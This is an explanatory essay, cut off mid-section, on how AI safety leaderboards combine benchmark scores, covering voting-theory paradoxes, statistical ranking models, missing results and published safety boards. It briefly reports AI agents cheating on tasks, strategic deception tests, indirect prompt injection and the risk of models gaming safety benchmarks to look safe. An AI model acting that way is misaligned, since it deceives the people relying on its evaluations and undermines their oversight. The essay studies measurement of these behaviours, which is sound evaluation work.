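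These rules don't need a common scale, which is why Stanford's HELM project originally used mean win rate for its language-model leaderboard. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that HELM used the mean score instead for its 2025 capabilities leaderboard. HELM made this change because win rates depend on which other models are in the table and can react strongly to small differences in score.

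The example shows how the order of two models can depend on a third. If the compilers remove C, which is in third place, the rank sums change from 9 for B, 10 for A and 17 for D to 8 for A, 9 for B and 13 for D. A now leads, although no score has changed. C ranks between B and A on H and T, so removing it cuts B's lead over A from two places to one on each of those benchmarks. A's lead over B on the other three benchmarks stays at one place.

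This happens with real models too. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) ranked language models on each of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, by averaging their ranks for accuracy, speed and output length. In world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked third of 15. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, moved Claude 3 Opus down to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. The paper found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

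Pairwise majority avoids the problem by comparing two models at a time. The model that leads on more benchmarks beats the other, regardless of how other models score. A beats B because it leads on R, J and G, and it also beats C and D, so it comes first with or without C. However, the rule ignores the size of the leads. A leads B by 2, 20 and 5 points on those three benchmarks, while B leads by 20 on H and 30 on T. Whether A should rank first depends on whether these point differences are meaningful.

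A more serious problem is that majorities can form a cycle. In *Beyond Arrow*'s formal logic example, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and length. No ranking can agree with all three results. *Beyond Arrow* reports at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every voting rule based only on rankings has a flaw of this sort. The theorem applies to benchmarks if they are treated as voters and the models as candidates. With at least three models and two benchmarks, no rule that uses only the benchmarks' orders can meet all of these conditions:

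- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of orders.
- **Coherent ranking:** the result is a complete order with no cycles.
- **Weak Pareto:** if every benchmark puts one model above another, the combined ranking does too.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the order of two models depends only on how each benchmark orders those two.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single benchmark always decides the result.

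Mean win rate and the Borda count violate independence, as removing C showed. Pairwise majority satisfies independence but can produce cycles. Ranking the models by R alone would satisfy every condition except non-dictatorship.

The theorem doesn't apply to the arithmetic mean, which uses the scores as well as the order of the models. The mean always gives a coherent ranking, and adding or removing a model can't reverse the order of two others. But averaging treats a point on one benchmark as worth a point on another. If the compilers scored honesty out of 20 instead of 100, every benchmark would still rank the models as before, but A's total would be 344 and B's 343, so A would come first. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, add that even scores on similar scales may not be comparable, since a point may be much easier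 to gain on one task than on another.

Rescaling doesn't always solve this. If we average min-max scores, the order of two models can again depend on which other models are included. This is why adding E, the model without refusals, moved C above A earlier.

The theorem only says that a rule must fail for some combination of orders, and real benchmarks may never produce that combination. Cycles are avoided, for example, if the orders are single-peaked, meaning that the models can be arranged along a line so that each benchmark ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it on either side. The five orders in the example are single-peaked along the line D, A, B, C. With an odd number of benchmarks, single-peaked orders guarantee that pairwise majority gives a coherent ranking.

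Gordienko and colleagues tested for this and two similar conditions on sets of three to five models. Pairwise majority gave a coherent ranking in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random orders. It always did so with three measures of accuracy, but did so in 81% of cases with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. Safety benchmarks are probably closer to the mixed case, since refusal and honesty are different things. Longer lists of models also create more opportunities for cycles.

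When no coherent ranking exists, the team suggests looking for a model that beats every other. If there isn't one, they suggest publishing a shortlist, which is the smallest group of models that all beat every model outside it. A shortlist may be as useful to a buyer as a ranking. In a separate collection of 80 datasets, 40 gave a full ranking, 21 more had an overall winner, and 18 of the other 19 had a shortlist smaller than the full list.

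### Diversity and stability

Zhang and Hardt try to measure how unstable a combined ranking is in practice, which can't be derived from Arrow's theorem. They define the diversity of a set of tasks as 1 minus Kendall's W, so tasks that rank the models identically have a diversity of 0. They define sensitivity as the largest shift in the combined ranking that they can produce with changes that ought to be irrelevant. They measure this shift by the share of model pairs that swap order and by the furthest that any model moves.

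For rankings based on average scores, the irrelevant change replaces some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This pulls all the models' scores on that task towards the level of guessing. If a share α of the answers stays intact, the models keep their order on the task but the gaps between them shrink to α times their old size, which is the same as multiplying the task's weight by α. In the example, randomising just over three-quarters of the answers on T would put A first. For rankings based on win rates, the irrelevant change is to start with the top 20% of models and add weaker ones.

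Zhang and Hardt applied this to seven score-based and eleven rank-based benchmarks, mostly of capability, and found that the more diverse ones were also more sensitive. Diversity and the share of model pairs that changed order had a correlation of 0.96 for the score-based benchmarks and 0.61 for the rank-based ones. SuperGLUE, whose language tasks are fairly similar, had a diversity of 0.13, and at worst 12% of pairs changed order. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which combined mathematics, science and common sense, had a diversity of 0.82, and at worst 54% of pairs changed order. No real benchmark had a clearly better trade-off between diversity and sensitivity than the straight line between a benchmark that copies one task many times and one made of random tasks.

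The sensitivity figures are worst cases. The search could reduce a task to 1% of its normal influence or less, and compilers who had deliberately given honesty a fifth of the weight would be unlikely to consider that change irrelevant. When at least half of each task's answers had to stay intact, the share of swapped pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard fell to 13%, though one model still moved 45% of the way along the ranking. The diversity figures also depend on the number of tasks. Six random rankings would have an average diversity of 0.83, so the rankings of the top 100 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard's six tasks barely agreed.

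The basic trade-off still seems right, and it matters for safety. Compilers include refusal, honesty and agent tasks because they differ, but those differences also make the combined ranking depend on the weight each task gets. The four agent-safety benchmarks with a W of 0.10 have a diversity of 0.90, higher than any of the seven score-based benchmarks.

Social Foundations of Computation, the group behind the study, has since released its tools as *BenchBench* (2024), a software package with a regularly updated comparison of multi-task benchmarks. Other researchers have looked for ways to manage the trade-off. *Position* (2026) recommends publishing diagnostics beside the mean, such as a model's win rate across tasks, but acknowledges that a low win rate can mean either a weak model or conflicting tasks.

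*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* considers another kind of stability, which is how many tasks a developer would have to train a model on to put it in first place. In the example, D could take first place under the mean by getting perfect scores on J and T, which would raise its average to 88. Under mean win rate, coming first on any two more benchmarks would only bring D level with B.

The same pattern appears in real data. On MMLU, with 22 models and 57 subjects, the typical model needed perfect scores on 16 more subjects to lead under the mean, 23 under the median, 29 under pairwise majority and between 44 and 45 under mean win rate. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks, the figures were 13, 12, 12 and 22, in the same order. Gordienko and colleagues assume that training on a task gives a perfect score and does no harm elsewhere, which favors anyone trying to game the ranking.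 The typical model also starts far from first place. But among models that could reach the top of BIG-Bench Hard by training on five tasks or fewer, pairwise majority was the hardest rule to exploit. Mean win rate therefore offers some protection against gaming, but its ranking also depends more on which models are included.

### Models with one hidden quality

Statistical models take another approach. They assume that each AI model has some underlying quality and that benchmark results are noisy evidence of it. The Bradley-Terry model, which the chatbot comparison site LMArena uses for its users' votes, gives each model a strength θ and assumes that

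probability that x beats y = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θₓ − θᵧ)))

The software then finds the strengths that make the observed results most likely. If each benchmark in the example counts as one contest between each pair of models, the strengths are 1.9 for B, 1.7 for A and 0.8 for C, with D fixed at 0. When every pair has the same number of contests, ranking models by strength gives the same order as ranking them by total wins, which is the Borda order.

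The fitted model gives B a 56% chance of beating A on a benchmark, although A won three of their five contests. B is favored because it beat C on every benchmark and A didn't. This makes sense if all the benchmarks measure a single quality. If they measure different things, B's record against C is weak evidence of how B compares with A.

*Pluralistic Leaderboards*, by Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, gives a clearer example, with two populations of users who rank six chatbots. In the first, 60% of users rank the chatbots from a to f and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. In the second, users have varied tastes, but everyone's favourite is a, b or c. For every pair of chatbots, the share of users who prefer one to the other is the same in both populations, so Bradley-Terry gives the same ranking. If users try only the top three, everyone in the second population will find their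 favourite, but 40% of users in the first will see only the three they like least. The same could happen on a leaderboard if 60% of the benchmarks tested refusal and 40% tested something that ranked the models in roughly the opposite order.

The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to whole rankings. It gives each model a positive strength γ and treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which each model's chance of being chosen next is its share of the remaining strength:

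probability of the order A, B, C, D = γ_A/(γ_A + γ_B + γ_C + γ_D) × γ_B/(γ_B + γ_C + γ_D) × γ_C/(γ_C + γ_D)

Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues (2025), in *ONEBench to Test Them All*, use it to combine individual test questions from many benchmarks. Each question counts as a voter that ranks the models that have answered it, so the method can mix pass-fail marks, numerical scores and human preferences. They point out a form of independence in the method's statistical model: the relative chances of two models don't depend on the others. This holds for the assumed probabilities, but the estimates can still shift when a model is removed. In the example, fitting the strengths from pairs puts B first with all four models and A first without C.

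Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, also estimates how hard each test is. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a simple version as the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined ranking of general ability from the research organisation Epoch AI:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope is how quickly scores rise around that point. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, two benchmarks are equally difficult, but scores rise from 20% to 80% over about 13 points of capability on one and about 35 on the other. The steeper benchmark better separates models of similar capability, but only near its own difficulty. Strong models are on the flat part of a saturated benchmark's curve, so it has little effect on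 how they are ranked. This is an advantage over min-max scaling, which gave R the largest weight.

The approach still depends on the compilers' choices. Ho and colleagues note that splitting a benchmark arbitrarily into two similar halves would in effect double its weight, so double counting remains a problem. The scale also depends partly on the assumptions. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the scale to IQ, where a gain of 15 points needn't mean the same thing at different levels.

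### Missing results

All the rules so far have had a full table to work with. Real tables have gaps, because developers publish different tests, old models disappear before new benchmarks arrive, and running everything costs money. Suppose A's developer doesn't publish its honesty score, and nobody else has run T on A. Here is what happens to A under the arithmetic mean:

| What the compilers do | A's average | A's rank |
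|---|---|---|
| Use the true score, 50 | 76.8 | 2 |
| Average A's other four scores | 83.5 | 1 |
| Drop T for every model | 83.5 | 1 |
| Fill in the mean of the other models, 66.7 | 80.1 | 2 |
| Fill in the score of the most similar model, 80 | 82.8 | 1 |
| Fill in the lowest score on T, 45 | 75.8 | 2 |
| Fill in zero | 66.8 | 3 |

Averaging whatever scores exist is the worst of these methods, because it compares models on different tests and lets a developer raise a model's average by leaving out a bad result. Mean win rate doesn't prevent this. If the compilers leave A out of the comparison on T, A's mean win rate over its other four benchmarks is 0.75 and B's over all five is 0.73, so A ranks above B.

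Using complete cases only means dropping either the models or the benchmarks that have gaps. The comparison stays fair for whatever remains, but it may no longer answer the original question. Both papers led by Gordienko dropped Gemini Pro from their MMLU data because HELM reported its results on only 5 of the 57 subjects, which is sensible when it removes one model out of 23. This approach would work poorly for developer-reported safety results. Stanford HAI found most of them missing, so there would be almost no models left to rank or almost no benchmarks to rank them on.

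Imputation means filling gaps with estimates. Zhang and Hardt used scores from the most similar models, and warned that this might have made their diversity figures less accurate. Imputation can go wrong, as in the example, where A most resembles B on the other four benchmarks, so it gets B's honesty score of 80 and takes first place. This is only justified if models that refuse alike are also equally honest, which the honesty test was meant to check.

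A more cautious approach is to try every possible score. A would rank first if its score on T were above 73, second if it were between 36 and 73, and third if it were below 36. Publishing A's rank as "1 to 3" is less satisfying than a single number, but it reflects the uncertainty about the missing score. Filling in the lowest score that any model got is cruder, but it gives most developers a reason to publish their scores.

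### Linking benchmarks through shared models

Statistical models that estimate a hidden quality for each AI model can handle missing results without filling them in. Suppose A has taken only benchmark J, B only benchmark T, and C both. A and B can then be compared through C. On J, A scores 90 and C scores 60. On T, B scores 80 and C scores 75. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, A's quality is 1.8 units above C's and B's is 0.3 units above C's, so A ranks above B.

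The Epoch Capabilities Index compares models that never took the same tests by linking them through overlapping results. The original version covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks with 1,324 scores, so only about a fifth of the table was full. By September 2026 it had grown to 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. To provide enough overlap for linking, each model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%. Each index value has a 90% credible interval, the range that has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the assumptions hold. Because the fit uses all the data at once, a model's value can shift when results for other models arrive, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*.

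Linking works well if one quality drives all the scores, which is a decent approximation for general capability. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the index explained an average of 71% of the variation. But it predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a coding benchmark and too high a score for several Claude models on one that uses images. Linking through C fails badly in the invented example because it can't detect that A is good at refusing but bad at telling the truth. It places A 1.8 units above C, which implies that A would score about 95 on honesty, but A's true score is 50.

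ONEBench has the strongest evidence that linking can still work when most results are missing. Ghosh and colleagues removed results at random from four existing leaderboards, then compared the Plackett-Luce ranking with the ranking by average score on the full data. The two rankings agreed about as closely with 95% of the results missing as with none missing. On the full data, Kendall's tau was 0.99 for the Open LLM Leaderboard, 0.88 for HELM and 0.64 for a leaderboard of models that read images, where the Borda count scored only 0.08. But the test treats the average as the correct answer, so it shows that Plackett-Luce can recover the usual ranking from few results, not that the ranking is right. The test also removed results at random, whereas the results that developers leave out are not a random sample.

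A missing result does not systematically bias the ranking if the reason it is missing is unrelated to the score, as when a laboratory runs out of money halfway through a list of benchmarks. It also causes little bias if the statistical model accounts for the reason. For instance, new benchmarks tend to be harder and mostly test new models, which would distort a simple average but not an index that estimates each benchmark's difficulty. But if developers withhold results because they were bad, no rule that treats the published results as representative can correct for the bias, and an index may even underestimate the benchmark's difficulty.

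Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may report only favourable scores, and tries to limit this bias by using its own tests and independent leaderboards, which report results whether favourable or not. Only 14 of its 59 benchmarks, mostly older ones, rely on scores from developers. Limiting the bias would be harder for a safety index, because many safety benchmarks have few independent results. If the index required four results per model, as Epoch AI does, and relied on the developers' reports in Stanford's table, at most one model would qualify.

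A safety index would also have to treat repeated tests differently. When a model has several scores on the same benchmark from different settings, Epoch AI takes the highest, because it wants to know the most that the model can do. That is reasonable for capability, but for safety it would hide the settings in which the model behaves worst, which are usually the ones a buyer most needs to know about.

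## How published safety leaderboards build their rank, and why some publish none

Most safety leaderboards avoid missing results by running the tests themselves, and many then take a plain average. The table compares six boards, including three not mentioned earlier. *Libra-Leaderboard* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) ranks models on safety and capability together. The *Alignment Leaderboard*, from Prolific, which recruits people for research studies, tests how models behave in simulated conversations. EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* (2026) grades models on matters such as human rights, democracy and historical accuracy.

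| Board | What goes in | Scale | Combining rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety, by Kaiyom and colleagues | 5 benchmarks | 0 to 1, higher is safer | Plain mean |
| Risk Index, by the Center for AI Safety | 6 tests | 0 to 100, lower is safer | Plain mean |
| Safety Index, by Artificial Analysis | 5 evaluations | Percentages, higher is better | Mean of refusal and compliance rates, weighted towards refusal |
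| Libra-Leaderboard, by Li and colleagues | 57 safety datasets and a capability score | 0 to 1, higher is better | Distance from a perfect score on both |
| *Alignment Leaderboard* | 37 behaviours in 6 categories | Percentage, higher is better | Share of scenarios passed |
| Safe AI Certificate, by EuroSafeAI | 3 sub-scores | 0 to 100, higher is better | Plain mean, then a letter grade |

All these scales have a fixed minimum and maximum, so adding a model can't reorder the others, as it can with min-max scores or win rates. The leaderboards differ much more in what they count as safety than in their scales.

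### What each board counts as safety

Kaiyom and colleagues chose benchmarks to cover six kinds of harm: violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. They took these from a taxonomy that earlier researchers had based on AI developers' acceptable use policies, so the list mostly reflects what companies forbid their customers to do. None of the benchmarks tests honesty under pressure or the behaviour of agents. BBQ is scored against an answer key, while each score on the other four benchmarks is the average of scores from two judge models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, both of which are also ranked on the leaderboard.

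Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest*, a catalogue entry based on version 1.17.0 of the leaderboard, has results for 81 models and marks XSTest as saturated. SimpleSafetyTests is also saturated, so 40% of the leaderboard's nominal weight is on benchmarks that can barely separate the models. The harder version of HarmBench, which uses automated attack text, lowered scores by 26% on average, but it doesn't count towards the combined score.

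The Risk Index is closer to what people usually mean by alignment. Besides MASK and the text adventure games, the Center for AI Safety tests resistance to jailbreaks, overconfidence on difficult academic questions, strategic deception in interactive stories, and usefulness on biology questions whose answers could help researchers or weapon makers. Two of the six tests measure bad conduct in text-based games, so such conduct gets a third of the nominal weight. The biology test may also reward ignorance, since a model that doesn't know the answer can't help a weapon maker.

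Artificial Analysis's index covers requests that nearly everyone would condemn, on subjects such as offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety and weapons capable of mass killing. The company adapted four of the five evaluations from the public benchmarks FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. It wrote the fifth to test whether models still refuse harmful requests under common jailbreaks. The index leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the correct response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy because it depends heavily on context.

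This is a reasonable place to start, since a refusal test needs some agreement about what models should refuse. But "Safety Index" is a broad name for a fairly narrow measure. Artificial Analysis has postponed deception and sycophancy to a later version, so a model that lies to its users or flatters them could still rank first.

The ranking also depends on test conditions. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' services, with any filters in place, but runs open-weight models (which anyone can download) locally without safety classifiers. This reasonably imitates a determined attacker, who can download a model and run it without filters. It is less useful to a company that plans to run an open-weight model behind its own filter, because the ranking doesn't include that combination.

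The Artificial Analysis index includes over-refusal but not honesty, while the Risk Index does the reverse. In the invented example, the closest match to the Risk Index is the average without H, which still ranks B first. The closest match to the Artificial Analysis index uses only R, J and H, and the top model depends on how much extra weight refusals get.

### How the formulas handle trade-offs

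Artificial Analysis combines two rates, the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests that it answers. With w as the weight on refusals, a weighted mean of the two is

score = w × refusal rate + (1 − w) × compliance rate

The company gives refusals more than half the weight because the harms are so serious. Suppose the refusal rate in the example is the average of R and J, which makes it 94.5 for A and 83.5 for B. The compliance rates, from H, are 75 and 95. With equal weights, B leads by 89.3 to 84.8. If refusals get twice the weight of compliance, A leads by 88.0 to 87.3. The order changes where

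w = compliance gap / (compliance gap + refusal gap) = 20 / (20 + 11) = 0.645

The rankings of real models can be just as sensitive to the weights. *FORTRESS* (2025) introduced the benchmark that Artificial Analysis later adapted. The benchmark gives each model a risk score and an over-refusal score, both from 0 to 100, with lower being better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.1 for risk and 21.8 for over-refusal, while OpenAI's o1 scored 21.7 and 5.2. The same formula puts o1 ahead unless risk gets more than 69% of the weight. Favoring refusals is easy to defend in general, but it is hard to justify giving risk 60% of the weight rather than 75%, and here that choice would decide which model ranks first.

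Li and colleagues faced a similar choice between safety and capability. They use the distance from an ideal point, here a perfect score on both, and subtract it from 1 so that higher is better:

score = 1 − √(((1 − safety)² + (1 − capability)²) / 2)

A model that scores 0.7 on both safety and capability beats one that scores 0.9 on safety and 0.5 on capability, by 0.70 to 0.64, although their simple averages are equal. The paper also considers the root mean square, which squares the scores themselves before averaging them. That would favour the second model, by 0.73 to 0.70.

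The formula treats safety and capability symmetrically. A model with 0.6 on safety and 0.9 on capability scores 0.71 and beats one with 0.9 on safety and 0.5 on capability, so the overall order is not a safety ranking. The formula also rewards balance only between the two main scores, so a model's average across safety tasks can hide a serious weakness. Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked first of the 26 models at launch, although it did badly on a task that tests resistance to prompt extraction.

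Libra-Leaderboard also changes its list of benchmarks each quarter. The team tests models on a sample of its safety datasets and releases all the questions from the previous round. This makes it harder for developers to train on the test questions, but a model's rank can change between quarters because the sample is different. About a third of the tasks are easy, with average scores above 0.9, so the ranking probably depends a good deal on whether a quarter's sample includes the hard ones. Li and colleagues also plan to add ratings from users who try to break the models in an online arena, which would change the ranking again.

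### Margins of error

Kaiyom and colleagues, Li and colleagues and the Center for AI Safety all launched their boards with single numbers and no uncertainty intervals. The *Alignment Leaderboard* does better. An AI model plays the user in conversations that test 37 behaviours, grouped under honesty, safety, robustness, non-manipulation, scheming and corrigibility (accepting human correction). Claude Opus 4.5 then scores each conversation from 1 to 5, where 4 or 5 is a pass, and the board ranks models by pass rate.

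The board gives every score a 95% confidence interval, which shows how much the score might vary with a different sample of scenarios. The target is 32 scenarios for each behaviour, or 1,184 in all. With that many independent scenarios, a pass rate of 90% would have a margin of about 1.7 points either way. The board also shows a wider interval that allows for similar results within a category. It compares two models on the same scenarios, so that neither benefits from easier ones.

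The board also adjusts for the number of comparisons. Twelve models make 66 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold about three pairs would appear to differ by chance even if all the models were equally good. The board therefore divides the threshold by the number of pairs, which lowers it to less than 0.1%. Few leaderboards are this careful, and many of the small gaps in rankings that people treat as meaningful would probably fail such a test.

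These intervals don't cover the choice of the 37 behaviours or how they are split between categories. If the pass rate pools all the scenarios, categories with more behaviours count for more. The intervals don't cover the choice of pass mark either. A model that scored 3 on every scenario and one that scored 1 would both have a pass rate of zero, though the board also prints the average mark, which would separate them. When the testers tried GPT-5.2 as a judge, it gave an average of 3.43 where Claude Opus 4.5 gave 4.06, so a stricter judge could lower pass rates a lot without disagreeing much about which responses were better.

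### Boards that publish no overall rank

Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026, the same day as the Artificial Analysis index. Gray Swan supported the risk taxonomy that Artificial Analysis published with its index, and the tracker's five general risk areas (security, data protection, harmful content, human-AI interaction and bias) closely match that taxonomy. The tracker adds four catastrophic risks. Its front page lists each benchmark's results separately, with no overall score or rank.

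Gaps in Gray Swan's results would make an overall score hard to calculate anyway. Gray Swan has 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports, but it has tested 54 models on its chemical and biological misuse benchmarks and only 20 on cheating by agents. Its report on GPT-6.2 Astra has 16 results, while its report on Gemini 4 Neon, published a day later, has 8.

The order of the models also changes from one benchmark to another. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places on the cheating benchmark. Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest on indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The intervals on a single benchmark can also be wide. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, and the top of that interval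 is just below the best Gemini 4 model's rate of 8.0%.

Some boards rank models on only one property. FAR.AI's board ranks them only on how well their safeguards resist misuse, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes the board as a floor, not a guarantee of safety. Scale AI ranks models on FORTRESS by their risk scores and prints the over-refusal scores in parentheses, so readers could see if a model came first by refusing everything.

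### The case for a single rank

The practical argument for a combined score is that some buyers can't compare separate results themselves. A company that wants an assistant for its customers may not have anyone who can interpret 17 benchmarks, and Artificial Analysis presents its index as a way to help such buyers choose. Without a combined score, they will probably judge models by one or two familiar tests and ignore the rest.

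Gray Swan's tracker publishes no overall rank, which left the journalist covering it to decide which of its 17 orderings to use. Faisal's report discusses other benchmarks and warns that a low cheating score doesn't show that a model is safe, but its headline and most of its rankings come from the cheating benchmark alone.

The other main argument is that a prominent alignment score would make companies compete to improve. The blogger fargento complains in *The missing column* that AI companies advertise new models with much the same capability benchmarks but have no comparable number for alignment. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7, for example, compared it with rival models on coding and tool use, but the alignment chart came further down and included only Anthropic's own models. Stanford HAI describes the same imbalance across the industry, with almost all leading developers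 reporting capability results but leaving gaps in their safety reporting. In fargento's view, a prominent score would also make software developers ask about alignment and researchers build better tests.

This is plausible, since companies compete on coding benchmarks, but HELM Safety has given models a single safety score since 2024 and those gaps remain. A score may need to appear in the companies' own comparison tables before it affects them much, and a company with a bad score has little reason to include it. fargento suspects this is partly why the column is missing.

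### The case against it

A combined score can hide a model's weakest area. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reports overall safety scores from 52.4% to 86.2%. Results varied much more by type of harm, with models averaging 95.7% on misinformation but only 24.3% on privacy and impersonation. A company that handles medical records might care only about the privacy and impersonation result, which it couldn't learn from the overall score.

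Printing each model's weakest area next to its rank takes almost no work and would improve most leaderboards. The Alignment Leaderboard does this in a column called "Weak Spot", which names the group of behaviours where each model fails most often. The column would be more useful if it also gave the model's score for that group, because even a model that is excellent at everything has a weakest area.

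A prominent rank also encourages companies to train for the tests. fargento accepts that this may be worse for alignment than for coding. The best way to look good at coding may well be to become good at it, but a model could learn to look safe on a benchmark without being safe elsewhere. People would then trust it more than they should, which the benchmark was supposed to prevent. The reply is that without public scores, people would have to trust each company's private tests, which outsiders can't check at all. With a public score, many people can at least look for signs of gaming.

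Compilers can make gaming harder by keeping the questions private, as Gray Swan does for its benchmarks. *Introducing the Artificial Analysis Decision Index v2* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes a separate ranking of models that make automated decisions. Private datasets now have 45% of the weight in that ranking, up from 25%. Artificial Analysis publishes the weight of every component, from 30% for a set of document tasks to 10% for a test of when to call a tool. The same update removed WildGuardTest, a test of recognising harmful text, because it was too saturated.

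Private questions stop a model from memorising the answers, but they don't stop a company from working only on the subjects that affect its rank. A developer can climb the Artificial Analysis Safety Index by improving refusals, but not by reducing flattery. Focusing on refusals isn't cheating, but it could leave users worse off if it makes something outside the index worse. Private questions also make it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the benchmark. Releasing them after each round, as Li and colleagues do, seems a good compromise.

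The last objection is that a ranking makes its compilers' values look like measurements. Somebody has to decide whether honesty is part of safety, and how many more harmless requests a model may refuse if it also refuses one more request for a bomb recipe. Artificial Analysis chose its harms with industry partners and developed its taxonomy with NVIDIA and Microsoft, so companies that sell AI models helped decide what the index should measure first. That doesn't mean they chose badly, and few people would leave out the harms they picked.

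Separate results don't avoid this problem entirely. Gray Swan also had to choose which 17 benchmarks to build, and it will have to make similar choices for the 12 more it plans to add with Nvidia. But a reader who doesn't care about one of the 17 can ignore it, whereas a reader of a combined score has to undo the formula first. Li and colleagues partly address this by letting users sort the models on any measure and expand the safety score into its parts. A single rank seems defensible as a starting point if readers can do this, because otherwise they have to accept the compilers' priorities or do without the ranking.

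### Profiles and tiers

A profile shows a model's scores on each benchmark side by side, like a row of the invented table without the average. Profiles take effort to read. Five scores each for four models are manageable, but 17 benchmarks and 78 models would fill more than 1,300 cells, even without intervals. Profiles suit buyers who already know which risks matter to them.

Tiers give models a grade instead of an exact rank. This makes sense when small gaps in score mean little, since two models with nearly equal scores usually get the same grade. EuroSafeAI gives an A for 80 or more, a B for 65 to 79, a C for 50 to 64 and a D for anything lower. It lists four criteria, but its preliminary table shows only three sub-scores, and every overall score matches their unweighted average.

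Of its 17 models, one has an A, 15 have a B and one has a C. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the A with a score of 81, while Claude Opus 4.6, with 79, has the same B as DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, with 65. Tiers hide many small, unreliable differences in score, but they exaggerate those that fall across a boundary. They can also be too wide to help a buyer much, as the B tier is here.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) combines tiers with profiles. Experts grade AI companies' safety practices rather than their models' behaviour, and the index publishes a letter grade for each domain and an overall result. In one domain, the grades ranged from B+ to D−. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. A B− corresponds to 2.7 on the institute's scale, so Anthropic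 missed it by 0.04. Very slightly more generous grading would have changed the headline, which readers can see because the number is published beside the letter.

### Stating an order only where the benchmarks agree

The most cautious approach is to rank one model above another only if it is at least as good on every benchmark and better on at least one, a relation called dominance. In the invented example, this orders only one of the six pairs, B above C. A and B can't be ordered because A is better at refusing and B scores higher on honesty. D can't be ranked below any other model because it has the best score on agent tasks.

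Dominance avoids many of the problems with combined scores. If B dominates C, then B has the higher weighted average for any positive weights, and rescaling a benchmark can't change that as long as higher scores remain higher. Other models in the table don't affect the comparison. Dominance is also useful to readers worried about the choice of benchmarks, because removing benchmarks can at worst leave the two models tied, and adding one can mean that neither dominates but can't make C dominate B.

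The drawback is that many pairs of models have no order. In FORTRESS, an extreme case, four of the models from lowest to highest risk are Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and their order by over-refusal is exactly the reverse. DeepSeek-R1 had the worst risk score, 78.1, but almost never refused a harmless request. None of the four is better than another on both measures, so a buyer has to decide how much over-refusal to accept in exchange for lower risk.

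In EuroSafeAI's published scores, one model dominates the other in 74 of the 136 pairs (54%), meaning that it scores at least as well on all three measures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 dominates 15 of the other 16 models. The exception is Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ranks eighth by average but has the highest score on one measure. These two are the only models that no other model dominates, so a buyer who accepts the three measures but not the equal weights could shortlist them. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks second by average but is not on the shortlist because Sonnet 4.6 dominates it.

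Dominance doesn't depend on the size of a lead, so a difference due to chance can create or prevent it. On the three benchmarks that Gray Swan shows on its front page for both models, GPT-6.2 Astra dominates GPT-6.2 Sol, but its lead on cheating is small (0.8% against 1.1%). One solution is to ignore any lead smaller than the margin of error. The compilers then have to decide how to treat a model that is slightly behind on many benchmarks, since small deficits could add up to a real one.

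A longer list of benchmarks also makes dominance rarer. If m benchmarks ranked two models independently and at random, with no ties, the chance that one model would dominate the other would be

probability = 2 × (1/2)ᵐ = 1 / 2ᵐ⁻¹

That gives 25% for three benchmarks, about 6% for five and 0.0015% for 17. Real benchmarks usually agree more than this, because some models are worse at nearly everything. Even so, adding a benchmark to cover a neglected risk will often leave fewer pairs with an undisputed order. In the example, without the agent benchmark G, dominance would settle four of the six pairs and put D last. With G included, nobody can call D the least safe model without first deciding how much its good behaviour as an agent should count.

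## Whether the benchmarks measure one property

In the invented example, leaving out the honesty test T moved A from second place to first. Whether that counts as a mistake depends on what the combined score is supposed to be. It may be an estimate of safety as a trait that each model has to some degree and each benchmark measures imperfectly. Leaving out a benchmark then makes the estimate less precise but doesn't change the trait being estimated. Alternatively, the list of benchmarks may define what the ranking means by "safety". Leaving one out then changes what the score measures, just as taking rent out of a price index changes what the index measures.

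### The trait reading and the definition reading

On the trait reading, every score is a mixture of the trait and an error:

score of model x on benchmark i = aᵢ + bᵢ × (safety of x) + error

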